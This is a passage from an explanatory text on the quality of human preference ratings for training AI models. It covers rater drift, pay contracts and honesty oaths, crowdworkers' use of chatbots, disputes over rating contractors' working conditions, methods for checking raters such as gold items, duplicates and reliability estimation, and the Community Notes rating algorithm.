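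Some drift appears only between sessions. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether a certain rhetorical device in research papers was annoying. They labelled the first and second batches on different days. One of them called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, but the rate was steady within each batch. The researchers had also hidden 80 repeated items in the work, and this person changed only two of them to "annoying" and none the other way. When a label is this rare, a few dozen repeats can easily fail to reveal a near doubling in its use.

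It isn't clear how much drift affects preference ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in raters' condition during the work systematically distort their preferences, and that this distortion carries over into the trained model. It would do most harm if tired raters tended to favour the same kind of answer, such as the more polished one. Giving each rater the items in a different order, as the voice assistant study did, at least keeps raters from all judging the same items when they are tired.

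Ratings can also drift as the answers change. When Ziegler and colleagues used scores from 1 to 10, the scores shifted during the model's training because raters adjusted to its changing output. Raters might have given a summary an 8 early on, but a 6 once they were used to better ones. Comparing answers side by side reduces this problem, but raters may still come to care about different things as the obvious errors disappear.

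Stiennon and colleagues included a fixed reference point in most batches: comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same early model. They tracked how often raters preferred each kind. The share stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence against a large general shift in how raters judged summaries. But it could also have stayed constant if one rater's change cancelled out another's, or if a new habit affected only judgments of later models' summaries.

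A developer could catch more by also repeating pairs from the qualifying test, including some that represent known weaknesses such as copying, and comparing each rater's new verdicts with the old ones. In medical education, *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, a systematic review, recommends mandatory refresher workshops and statistical feedback for examiners. For people who rate AI responses, it probably makes more sense to schedule refreshers based on the results of these repeats than at fixed intervals, since some raters keep their standard for years and others lose it within a session.

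## Binding raters through pay, contracts and pledges

A trained rater who knows the criteria can still click through a batch without reading the answers. Paying raters for measured quality gives them a reason to be careful even on judgements that nobody checks, but the case for it is mostly theoretical. Honesty oaths and requests not to use AI models have small effects on average, though some oaths work much better than others.

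### Effort as a choice

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats careful rating as a choice that depends on pay. It uses the principal-agent model, which economists apply when one party (the principal, here the company) pays another (the agent, here the rater) for work it can't fully observe. The rater chooses an effort rate η (eta), the share of items to judge carefully, and in effect flips a coin for the rest. The company sees only the results on a sample of n items.

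Rater's payoff = G(w) − E(η)

Company's payoff = μ(η) − w

Here w is the pay, G(w) is its value to the rater, E(η) is the burden of effort η on the rater, and μ(η) is the value of the ratings to the company. Each additional unit of effort is at least as burdensome to the rater as the previous unit and adds no more value for the company than the previous unit did, so the company may not want full effort.

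The rater passes or fails each item in the sample, for example by repeating an earlier judgement or by matching an expert's. The chance of passing is

P(pass) = (1 + cη) / 2

where c, between 0 and 1, describes how informative the check is. Someone who flips a coin on every item passes half the time. If c is 0.8, someone who judges every item with care passes 90% of the time.

### Two contracts for the same rater

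Suppose the company checks 20 items from a batch and c is 0.8. Effort costs the rater $50 × η², where η is the level of care, so full care costs $50 and 80% care costs $32. The rater will take the job only if the pay exceeds this cost by at least $150. Each extra percentage point of care is worth 80 cents to the company. The company wants 80% care because the next point would also cost the rater about 80 cents. Assume for now that the rater cares only about average pay.

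The company could, for example, pay a base of $119 plus a $73 bonus for passing at least 15 of the 20 checks. A rater who is careful on 80% of items passes each check with probability 0.82 and gets the bonus about 86% of the time.

Alternatively, pay could rise in line with measured quality:

pay = α + β × (share of checks passed)

The rater's average pay then rises by βc/2 for each unit of η. The rater stops adding effort when the next bit costs more than it earns, so the company gets its target η* by setting β = 2E′(η*)/c, where E′ is the cost of one more unit of effort. At 80% care, E′ is $80, so β is 2 × 80 / 0.8 = $200. The variable part averages $200 × 0.82 = $164. Total pay must average $182 to cover the rater's $150 and the $32 of effort, so the base α is $18.

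| Effort rate | Cost of effort | Average pay with threshold | Left after effort | Average pay with linear contract | Left after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $121 | $121 | $118 | $118 |
| 60% | $18 | $161 | $143 | $166 | $148 |
| 80% | $32 | $182 | $150 | $182 | $150 |
| 100% | $50 | $191 | $141 | $198 | $148 |

Both contracts make 80% care the rater's best choice, but a badly chosen threshold can discourage effort. If the rater had to pass 17 checks for a $40 bonus, 80% care would cost $32 and win the bonus only half the time, so the rater would do best with almost no effort.

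Most people also dislike uncertain pay. Even if a rater's effort is exactly 80%, luck in the sample makes pay vary, with a standard deviation of about $25 under the threshold contract and $17 under the linear one. A company has to pay a risk-averse rater extra to accept this uncertainty, which it wouldn't have to do if it could observe effort perfectly.

Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the company's shortfall against perfect observation shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best threshold contract and 1/n under the best linear one, where n is the number of checked items. No contract can improve on the 1/n rate. Going from 100 checked items to 400 would cut the linear contract's shortfall to 25% of its original size, but the threshold contract's only to about 44%. These rates describe large samples, so they don't show which contract is cheaper when n is 20.

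The threshold contract improves more slowly because raters adjust their effort to it. Luck matters less in a larger sample, so a rater can save effort by aiming just above the threshold, but will still sometimes miss it. According to earlier work that the paper cites, the contract's shortfall would shrink exponentially if raters could choose only between a few levels of effort, such as careful and careless.

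Less reliable checks also require more checked items. If a fully careful rater passed only 70% of checks instead of 90%, the linear contract would need about six times as many checked items to keep the shortfall the same.

### Assumptions that may fail

The assumption most likely to cause trouble is that careless raters choose at random, because many probably use a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer. If the company checks raters by repeating items, someone who always uses this shortcut will pass every check and earn the full $218 under the linear contract with almost no effort, even though their ratings contain a systematic error.

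The model also assumes that raters put the same effort into every item. In practice, they may read short answers in full and skim long ones, or save their effort for items that look like checks. The model also assumes that quality depends only on effort, but a bonus won't help someone with no medical training recognise a dangerous drug interaction in the few minutes a rating takes.

To set the right pay, the company needs to know what effort costs the rater. If full care cost $60 instead of $50 in the example, the linear contract would leave the rater with at most about $145, and the rater should turn the job down. Costs surely differ between people, so a single contract will pay some raters too much and others too little.

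The linear contract can also require an unrealistic base payment. If the rater's alternative were worth $100 instead of $150, the base would be minus $32, and someone who failed every check would owe the company money. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that the range of possible pay is wide enough to avoid such problems, but minimum wage laws and fairness may narrow it.

Finally, the rater has to believe that the company will pay as promised, which the model takes for granted.

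### A bonus for getting gold items right

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers tested a threshold bonus on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person saw nine pairs of answers to risky questions, such as how to cyberbully a classmate, and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were gold items, which the researchers had picked because the correct choice was nearly certain.

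For 45 people, the two gold items looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same items with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. The researchers told everyone they would get a bonus, worth half the base payment, only if they answered the attention check correctly. The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven items, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Type of gold item | Accuracy of people who got both right | Accuracy of people who missed at least one | Gap |
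|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the other items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Ordinary-looking gold items therefore separated accurate raters from less accurate ones somewhat better. But with seven items per person, 11.1 points is less than one item, and the difference between the two gaps is only 4.1 points, which could easily be chance in groups this small.

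The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made raters more careful, because every rater could earn it and no comparison group rated the same items without it. Raters who misjudge a gold item about safety are also likely to misjudge other safety items, whatever the pay, so the larger gap may reflect ability or opinion as well as effort.

Liu, Cai and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Christopher Harris in which rewards based on gold items improved workers' accuracy on human resources tasks. They also see one advantage in threshold bonuses despite the slower rate, because a company can use the bar to keep effort within a known range, which linear pay does not guarantee.

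### Pay by the hour or by the item

When raters are paid a fixed amount per rating, they earn less per hour by taking more care. Suppose a company pays $2 per pair, and a pair takes five minutes to judge carefully or one minute to guess. A careful rater earns $24 an hour and a careless one $120. Over 100 pairs, guessing saves 400 minutes, worth $160 at the careful rater's hourly rate. A quality bonus would have to exceed that amount to give raters a financial reason to read the answers.

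Raters paid by the hour gain nothing by rushing or by being careful, and they can work slowly without losing pay. The company pays for the extra time, so it has a reason to set time limits. If it allows three minutes for a pair that needs five and doesn't pay for any time beyond that, hourly pay creates much the same incentive to rush as payment by the item.

Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, pays its contractors per task, according to *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert, identified as Victoria, who worked for an AI lab through a talent broker. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over the limit.

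Hourly pay with generous time limits and some gold items seems the safer choice for preference ratings, because careful reading takes most of the time. This argument rests only on incentives, but a company could test it by randomly assigning raters to the two pay methods, keeping average earnings equal, and comparing their accuracy on hidden gold items.

### Honesty oaths

A pledge costs almost nothing, and a developer can add one to any rating task. The largest test of pledges, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), used a tax game. In it, 21,506 people in the UK and US earned money in a sorting task and reported their own income. The researchers took 35% of the reported income as tax, which went to the Red Cross, so participants could keep more by reporting less. Each participant took one of 21 oaths or none.

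Without an oath, people declared 82.3% of their income on average. Taken together, the oaths improved compliance only slightly (Cohen's d = 0.09). A meta-analysis of 124 earlier effects had found a d of 0.27, but correcting for publication bias reduced this to as little as 0.14.

Some oaths did much better than the average. In the published version of the study, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) report that 10 of the 21 oaths significantly raised compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath named the exact behaviour, asking people to promise to be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". Average compliance with this oath was 89.7%, and the share of people who under-reported fell from 31.3% to 18.5%. Average compliance was 85.0% with a general promise to provide honest information. It was 82.7% with an oath about earning the trust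 of fellow citizens, almost the same as with no oath.

Retyping the oath worked about as well as ticking a box. People who took the oath just before reporting were slightly more honest than those who took it earlier, but the researchers had decided in advance that a difference this small wouldn't matter in practice.

The tax game doesn't resemble rating very closely. Its players knew their true income and had to decide whether to lie about it, but a careless rater may stop reading after the first paragraph without ever deciding to lie. A pledge is more likely to help if careless raters would have to lie to make it, for example if raters confirm at the end of each batch that they read both answers in full. The study also took place in a single sitting, so it doesn't show whether an oath still has an effect after the hundredth batch.

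### Asking raters not to use AI models

A rater can also save effort by asking a chatbot which answer is better. Most of the evidence of chatbot use concerns written work, because it leaves traces in text. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, asked workers on Prolific to summarise medical abstracts and used a trained classifier to detect AI-written text. When workers received no instructions about AI, about a third of the summaries seemed to be AI-written.

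They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine groups. Some workers got no request, some got an indirect request to use their own words, and some got a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models. The researchers also made AI harder to use for some workers by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. The table shows five of the nine groups.

| Request and obstacle | Detected AI use | Admitted AI use |
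|---|---|---|
| No request, no obstacle | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Indirect request only | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| Direct request only | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Direct request, abstract as image | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Direct request, no copy and paste | 15.8% | 9.1% |

On its own, the direct request cut admitted use by about four fifths but detected use by only about an eighth. Some workers probably kept using AI and stopped admitting it. Of 31 workers who gave themselves away, for example by pasting in text from the ChatGPT website, only 11 admitted using AI.

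Averaged over all three obstacle conditions, detected use was 24.4% without a request and 18.6% with a direct one. The published version, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, reports that the direct request significantly reduced use. But the request also warned workers that the researchers would be monitoring them, which may explain part of the effect. Workers who got the direct request also kept about 6% fewer of the abstract's important keywords in their summaries.

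These figures date from 2023, and the obstacles are weaker now that common AI tools can read images. In a more recent survey, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers had noticed AI-written ones. About 21 of those 44, based on the paper's percentages, had warned workers about AI use beforehand. The survey couldn't measure how many workers heeded the warnings, so this doesn't show that warnings fail. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

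A preference rating is a click, so a developer can't look for signs of AI use in a rater's writing style. AI use could still have a large effect on the data. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels closer to the model's. AI models evaluated against these labels scored much higher than they did against labels from people working alone.

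If many raters consult the same model, their agreement rate may well rise because they are relying on the same answers. Consulting a model could also help them pass gold items and repeat their earlier judgements. Threshold bonuses and linear pay would then reward AI use. The ratings might become more accurate on factual questions, but a developer who wanted to know what people prefer would be measuring the model's output instead.

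### Monitoring volunteers

The effort model relies on pay, so it explains little about why volunteers are careful. Volunteers may care about the project, enjoy the work or want recognition. Some might see a hidden test as a sign of distrust and put in less effort or leave, while others might welcome it as proof that the project takes quality seriously.

The experiments on gold items, oaths and AI use all involved paid participants, so their results don't show which reaction is more common among volunteers. OpenAssistant gave its volunteers points and listed suspected troublemakers, but had no unmonitored group for comparison. A similar project could tell a random half of its new volunteers about its quality checks, then compare how accurate the two halves are and how many people in each come back.

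### Working conditions at large AI companies

Reports from raters suggest that the terms of their work can change quickly, sometimes in ways that make the criteria harder to apply. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report about contractors who evaluated Google's Gemini models. The contractors had been free to skip questions that needed expertise they lacked, but new instructions reportedly told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

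Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help to measure, in aggregate, how well its systems work. That is a fair defence if Google separates ratings of style from ratings of accuracy. If it doesn't, a rater who can't check a medicine dose may favour the better-written answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite a proposal for the opposite approach, a payment scheme that encourages workers to skip questions they aren't confident about.

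The Gemini contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, and for its subcontractors. In September 2025, WIRED reported that more than 200 of them had lost their jobs without warning amid a dispute over pay and conditions. Workers said the conditions hurt morale and made it harder to do the job well, according to a repost of the article, *Hundreds Of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using their ratings to train an AI system that could replace them.

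Early members of the more qualified group of raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, while GlobalLogic later hired others through contractors at $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Two raters filed complaints with the US National Labor Relations Board. Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* quotes Google's reply that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors are the employers and are responsible for working conditions.

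Other companies face similar complaints. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale. Outlier's terms allow it to delay payment during an investigation and to close an account without notice for any reason. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers on such platforms, and nearly all described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay. One had labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended, and days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

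Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. As of November 17, 2026, the judge had not ruled on final approval of the settlement. A separate lawsuit accuses Mercor of misclassifying its experts as contractors, monitoring their screens and deducting hours before paying them.

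Some companies also watch attendance and pace closely. A Kenyan worker for Sama, an outsourcing company that supplied trainers for Meta's AI systems, told Arends that Meta's tracking software recorded everything from bathroom breaks to daily productivity. Employers can use such data to check that raters are at their desks, but not that they have read both answers.

These accounts come mostly from workers in disputes with their employers, and none measures the quality of ratings. But they cast doubt on whether raters can rely on the contract. A quality bonus is a weaker incentive if the company can withhold pay or close the account for unrelated reasons, and a rater who expects the project to end next week has less to gain from a good record. A company could measure the effect by comparing raters' accuracy on similar gold items before and after it shortens a deadline or cuts pay.

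## Checking raters without reviewing each rating

Pay and contracts can reward careful work only if the developer can measure it. A developer who can't review every rating can test raters on a small share of their work or compare them with one another, but each method misses some kind of fault.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | A random sample of items that an expert also judges | Share on which rater and expert agree | Mistakes the expert makes too |
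| Duplicate items | Items that one rater sees twice | Share on which the rater repeats the choice | A wrong rule that the rater always applies |
| Gold items | Hidden items with a near-certain answer | Share the rater gets right | Poor judgement on close calls |
| Several raters per item | Independent ratings of the same item | A majority choice and the amount of disagreement | Mistakes that most raters share |
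| Reliability estimates | Overlapping ratings from many raters | Error rates for each rater and a probable answer for each item | Shared mistakes, which pass for accuracy |

### Expert review of a sample

An expert can judge the quality of a batch of ratings by checking a fairly small sample. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) describes two ways to do this, confidence intervals, which give a likely range for the batch's error rate, and acceptance sampling, which gives a rule for accepting or rejecting the batch. For example, a developer could have an expert check 100 ratings from a large batch and reject the batch if more than nine are wrong. This rule would reject a batch with 5% errors about 3% of the time and accept one with 15% errors about 6% of the time.

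It takes many more items to find out how careful one rater is, especially when the expert has only an opinion about which answer is better. Liu, Wang and colleagues, whose effort model also underlies the contracts described earlier, give this formula:

P(rater agrees with expert) = (1 + c̄η) / 2

Here η is the share of items that the rater judges with care, and c̄ is the average over all items of

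c = 4 × (p − 1/2) × (p_e − 1/2)

where p is the probability that the rater, when careful, chooses answer A, and p_e is the probability that the expert does. If both would choose A 90% of the time, c is 0.64. If both would choose it 60% of the time, c is only 0.04, so a close call reveals almost nothing about effort.

When the rater and the expert lean in opposite directions, c is negative. If c averages –0.1, a fully careful rater would agree with the expert 45% of the time and a rater choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the review would make the careful rater look worse.

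Suppose a developer wants to tell a rater who is careful on 80% of items from one who is careful on all of them, with a 5% risk of error each way. If c̄ is 0.3, they agree with the expert 62% and 65% of the time. A value of 0.3 is what we would get if careful raters and the expert each chose the more popular answer on 77% of occasions. The standard approximation for the number of items is

n = [1.645 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

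where p₀ is 0.62, p₁ is 0.65, and 1.645 is the cutoff that leaves 5% in one tail of the normal curve. The result is about 2,785 items. At five minutes each, the expert would need 232 hours to assess one rater.

Some tasks are easier to check. In OpenAI's 2020 summary project, raters agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs. If those raters were fully careful, c̄ was 0.54, and the expert would need about 705 items.

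Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that it takes 100 to 500 items to reduce the combined risk of the two errors to a reasonable level on three real preference datasets (PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra). Far fewer items are enough on a fourth, Skywork, where most preferences are clear.

These numbers are a best case because the calculation assumes the reviewer knows, for every pair, exactly how likely a careful rater is to choose each answer. The reviewer can then give clear pairs more weight and adds no errors of their own. In the example with c̄ = 0.3, knowing only the more popular answer to every pair would cut the requirement from 2,785 items to about 680. Real experts don't have this knowledge, and the researchers had to estimate some of the probabilities with reward models.

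Checking even a few hundred ratings per rater is impractical. Liu, Wang and colleagues imagine a rater who produces 1,000 ratings a week. A company that could afford to have experts recheck several hundred of them could hire the experts to do the rating instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

### Duplicate items

A cheaper check is to show raters some of their earlier items again and count how often they repeat their choice. Liu, Wang and colleagues give the probability as

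P(rater repeats the choice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ) / 2

where δ (delta) measures how much a careful rater wavers. On a share δ of the items judged with care, the second choice is no better than a coin flip. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats 95% of choices and one who is careful on 80% of items repeats 86%. About 107 duplicates are enough to tell these two apart, which adds roughly nine hours of the rater's time and none of an expert's. The check also doesn't penalise unusual tastes, because it compares raters only with themselves.

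The table shows how strongly both methods depend on c̄ and δ.

| Check | Agreement at full care | Agreement at 80% care | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, c̄ = 0.3 | 65% | 62% | 2,785 |
| Expert, c̄ = 0.54 | 77% | 72% | 705 |
| Duplicates, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | 107 |
| Duplicates, δ = 0.64 | 68% | 64% | 1,866 |

The last row comes from a real test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). People compared chatbot answers to their own questions, and ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when the original preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight. If these people were fully careful both times, δ was 0.64, and duplicates would be only slightly better than an expert with a c̄ of 0.3.

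That is probably too pessimistic. Participants could also call the two answers about the same, so moving from a slight preference to a tie counted as a change. Some may have been careless, and 75 pairs is a small sample. But δ = 0.1 still looks optimistic for close comparisons. A developer should measure δ on people known to be careful before using duplicates to judge anyone else.

The formula also assumes that a rater who judged an item carefully the first time will also judge it carefully the second time. If care varied independently between the two occasions, a rater with 80% care would repeat only 79% of choices when δ is 0.1, and about 41 duplicates would be enough.

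A more serious objection is that a rater who consistently applies the wrong rule passes the test. Someone who always picks the longer answer repeats 100% of their choices, compared with 95% for the careful rater.

Showing the two answers in reverse order the second time exposes the habit of always clicking on the left answer, because the rater then contradicts every earlier choice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated how similar two responses were, reversed its repeated pairs. It also included pairs of identical responses, and 46 of the 48 judgements on these gave the maximum similarity score. Neither check would catch a rater who always prefers the longer answer.

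Dropping every rater who fails the checks is also unsafe. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency is directionally biased, so removing inconsistent raters can shift the verdicts as well as reduce the noise.

### Gold items

Gold items can reveal that a rater is consistently applying a wrong rule, but only if the rule gives the wrong answer on some of them. If the shorter answer is clearly better in half of the gold items, a rater who always picks the longer one will score 50%.

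In the expert formula, gold items have c close to 1. If careful raters get 98% of gold items right and the answer key is certain, c̄ is 0.96. Telling 80% care from full care then takes about 62 gold items, compared with 2,785 ordinary items at c̄ = 0.3.

Liu, Cai and colleagues set two requirements for gold items. The right answer should be nearly certain, because otherwise a rater who chooses the other answer may sincerely prefer it. Gold items should also look like the rest of the work, because raters who recognise them can make an effort only on those items. The paper's example of an unsuitable item is a question about the history of the bed with two similar answers.

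The researchers suggest building a set of gold items as follows:

1. A reward model estimates the probability p̂ that people would prefer the first answer in each pair.
2. The developer calculates a certainty score, 2 × |1/2 − p̂|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for complete certainty.
3. The developer keeps the pairs with the highest scores.
4. Human experts remove any that still seem doubtful.

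Liu, Cai and colleagues tested this selection method with the Skywork reward model on six datasets. On most of them, among the 10% of pairs the model was most certain about, its choice matched the existing label more than 90% of the time. They recommend using from a few tens to about a hundred gold items, because raters can learn to spot and exploit a small set. Their own experiment with hidden gold items, described earlier, used only two.

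A reward model can be wrong with high confidence, as Anthropic's was about some polished but misleading answers. If the experts checking the gold items missed such an error, the developer would penalise the raters who judged the answers correctly.

Items whose correct answers are certain tend to be easy, so a high score on them shows that a rater is paying attention, but not that the rater can judge a subtle medical error.

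*Play Favorites* (2025) describes a project that tested raters' attention and judgement separately. To check attention, the researchers altered existing answers so that they deserved a low score on a particular quality. They removed raters who repeatedly failed these checks and had other people redo their work. To test judgement, the researchers compared raters' scores on 210 randomly chosen items with those of a more experienced team. The random selection could include close calls, where a "correct" score meant only that the rater agreed with the experienced team.

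### Several raters per item

The same project had three people rate every item, and all three agreed 81% of the time. Some of this agreement was probably due to chance, because the scores were heavily concentrated on a few values. Collecting three ratings per item triples the cost, but it shows where people disagree, and the majority can be noticeably more accurate than one person, as OpenAI's summary project found.

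Extra raters remove only independent errors, so even a majority of 300 will repeat a mistake that most of them share.

A simple majority also gives every rater the same weight. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time choose B. If their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely to be right before the vote, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is right and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is right. A is therefore four times as likely as B to be right, although it lost the vote.

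### Estimating each rater's reliability

In practice, the developer doesn't know these accuracy rates. Dawid and Skene (1979) published a method for estimating them from the pattern of agreement among raters, without an answer key. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to preference ratings with three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie.

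The method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater uses each label when the true answer is A, B or a tie. This is more informative than a single accuracy rate. A rater who avoids committing, for example, will have high numbers in the tie column even when one answer is better. The calculation goes through these steps:

1. Start with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority choice.
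2. Use these answers to estimate each rater's confusion matrix, and how common each answer is overall.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item. For answer A, multiply A's overall frequency by the probability that each rater would give the label they gave if A were right. Do the same for B and for a tie, then scale the three results so that they add up to 1.
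4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing much.

Raters who often side with the probable answers gain influence, which in turn changes the probable answers. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation, or EM.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the method on simulated votes from three, five or seven people per item. The method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. The gain was 3.0 to 3.5 points when none of the simulated raters was adversarial. A simpler rule, which raised a rater's weight after each agreement with the consensus, hardly beat the majority vote. The weight of any rater who agreed more often than not drifted towards the maximum, so mediocre raters came to have as much influence as experts.

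The method assumes that raters make errors independently, as the simulated raters did, but real raters often don't. Suppose two of three raters always choose the longer answer and the third judges correctly. The majority choice is then always the longer answer, so even with more data of the same kind, the method would score the two as almost perfect and count the third rater's correct choices of shorter answers as errors.

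Human gold labels can serve as an outside reference for checking raters. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two AI classifiers with the same method and used 400 human gold labels to set the starting estimates. A developer of preference data could use gold items in the same way, but the estimates may drift from that starting point if later steps are free to change them.

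### Training on reliability estimates

Huang and colleagues used these estimates to build a training method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). It drops every pair whose most probable answer is a tie and gives the remaining pairs more weight when reliable raters agree.

To calculate the weight, RGPO first averages the diagonal of each rater's confusion matrix, which gives a reliability score. Someone who labels at random would score 0.33. The method adds up the scores of the raters on each side and computes the entropy H, a measure of how evenly they are split. H is 0 when all raters who expressed a preference chose the same answer and 1 when the two sides are equally strong. The main version of the training weight is

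weight = (tanh(1 − H) + 1) / 2

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 at 0 to 0.76 at 1. A unanimous pair therefore gets a weight of 0.88. A pair that splits five equally reliable raters three to two gets 0.51, so it still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

The researchers tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has 227 raters, and on HelpSteer2. They trained two small language models with three existing methods, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and its relatives SimPO and IPO. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of an older version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, corrected for length. Each cell gives the win rate without RGPO, then with it.

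| Training data and method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3% | 49.1% |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% → 38.3% | 50.8% → 52.0% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% → 63.3% | 73.1% → 80.1% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% → 42.9% | 54.6% → 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% → 31.8% | 44.3% → 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% → 40.3% | 31.0% → 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% → 38.8% | 47.6% → 48.2% |

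RGPO improved 32 of 36 results when uncorrected win rates and a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, are included. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and ten of those came with SimPO, which did very badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO. All four declines involved Qwen and were 1.1 points or less. After training on HelpSteer2, Qwen scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 than it had before training, whichever method was used, so by that measure, better use of the ratings did not make them worth training on.

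Most of the benefit seems to come from the reliability estimates rather than the weights. With DPO on MultiPref, Llama's length-corrected win rate was 38.3% with both parts, 37.5% without the weights, and 35.8% without the estimates, close to the 35.6% of plain DPO. The estimates also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2, so RGPO trained on about 7,400 MultiPref pairs instead of 9,200. Removing the pairs on which raters said they were least confident helped less.

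These results show that the estimates are useful for training, but not that they identify good raters, because nobody compared the reliability scores with gold items or expert judgements. Some MultiPref raters had scores below 0.4 mainly because they had rated very few items. Estimates based on so few ratings are unstable, so it would be unfair to dismiss a rater because of them.

HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated ratings in the same position in the data as if they came from one person. Each of the six "raters" they scored may combine the work of many people.

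RGPO also assumes that every pair has one true preference, which Huang and colleagues describe as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer. A careful rater whose tastes differ from everyone else's will still get a low reliability score. The earlier analysis of diverging preferences showed that much of the disagreement in these same two datasets reflects taste.

### Community Notes

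The social network Twitter, now X, launched its fact-checking system Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to potentially misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful.

Meta runs a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, volunteers rate a note "helpful" or "not helpful" and can then give reasons, such as whether it is relevant to the post, easy to understand and neutral in its language. These criteria are much like those for chatbot answers.

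Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain how the algorithm on X combines the ratings. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous rater u is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The term i_n is the part of the note's helpfulness that viewpoint and generosity don't explain. The algorithm infers the viewpoints from which raters tend to agree with each other.

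Suppose μ is 0.4, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and half of them have a viewpoint of 1 and half of –1. The predictions for two notes could look like this:

| Note | i_n | f_n | Rating from viewpoint 1 | Rating from viewpoint –1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | Not shown |
| Broadly helpful | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Shown |

Raters with viewpoint 1 like both notes equally, but only the second reaches the i_n threshold of 0.40. Notes with an i_n of –0.08 or below count as not helpful, and those in between need more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same formula and thresholds for the core of the system.

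When the algorithm fits these numbers, it penalises large values of i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_u and f_n. It therefore uses viewpoint to explain as much of the ratings as it can, and a note gets a high i_n only if raters with different viewpoints like it.

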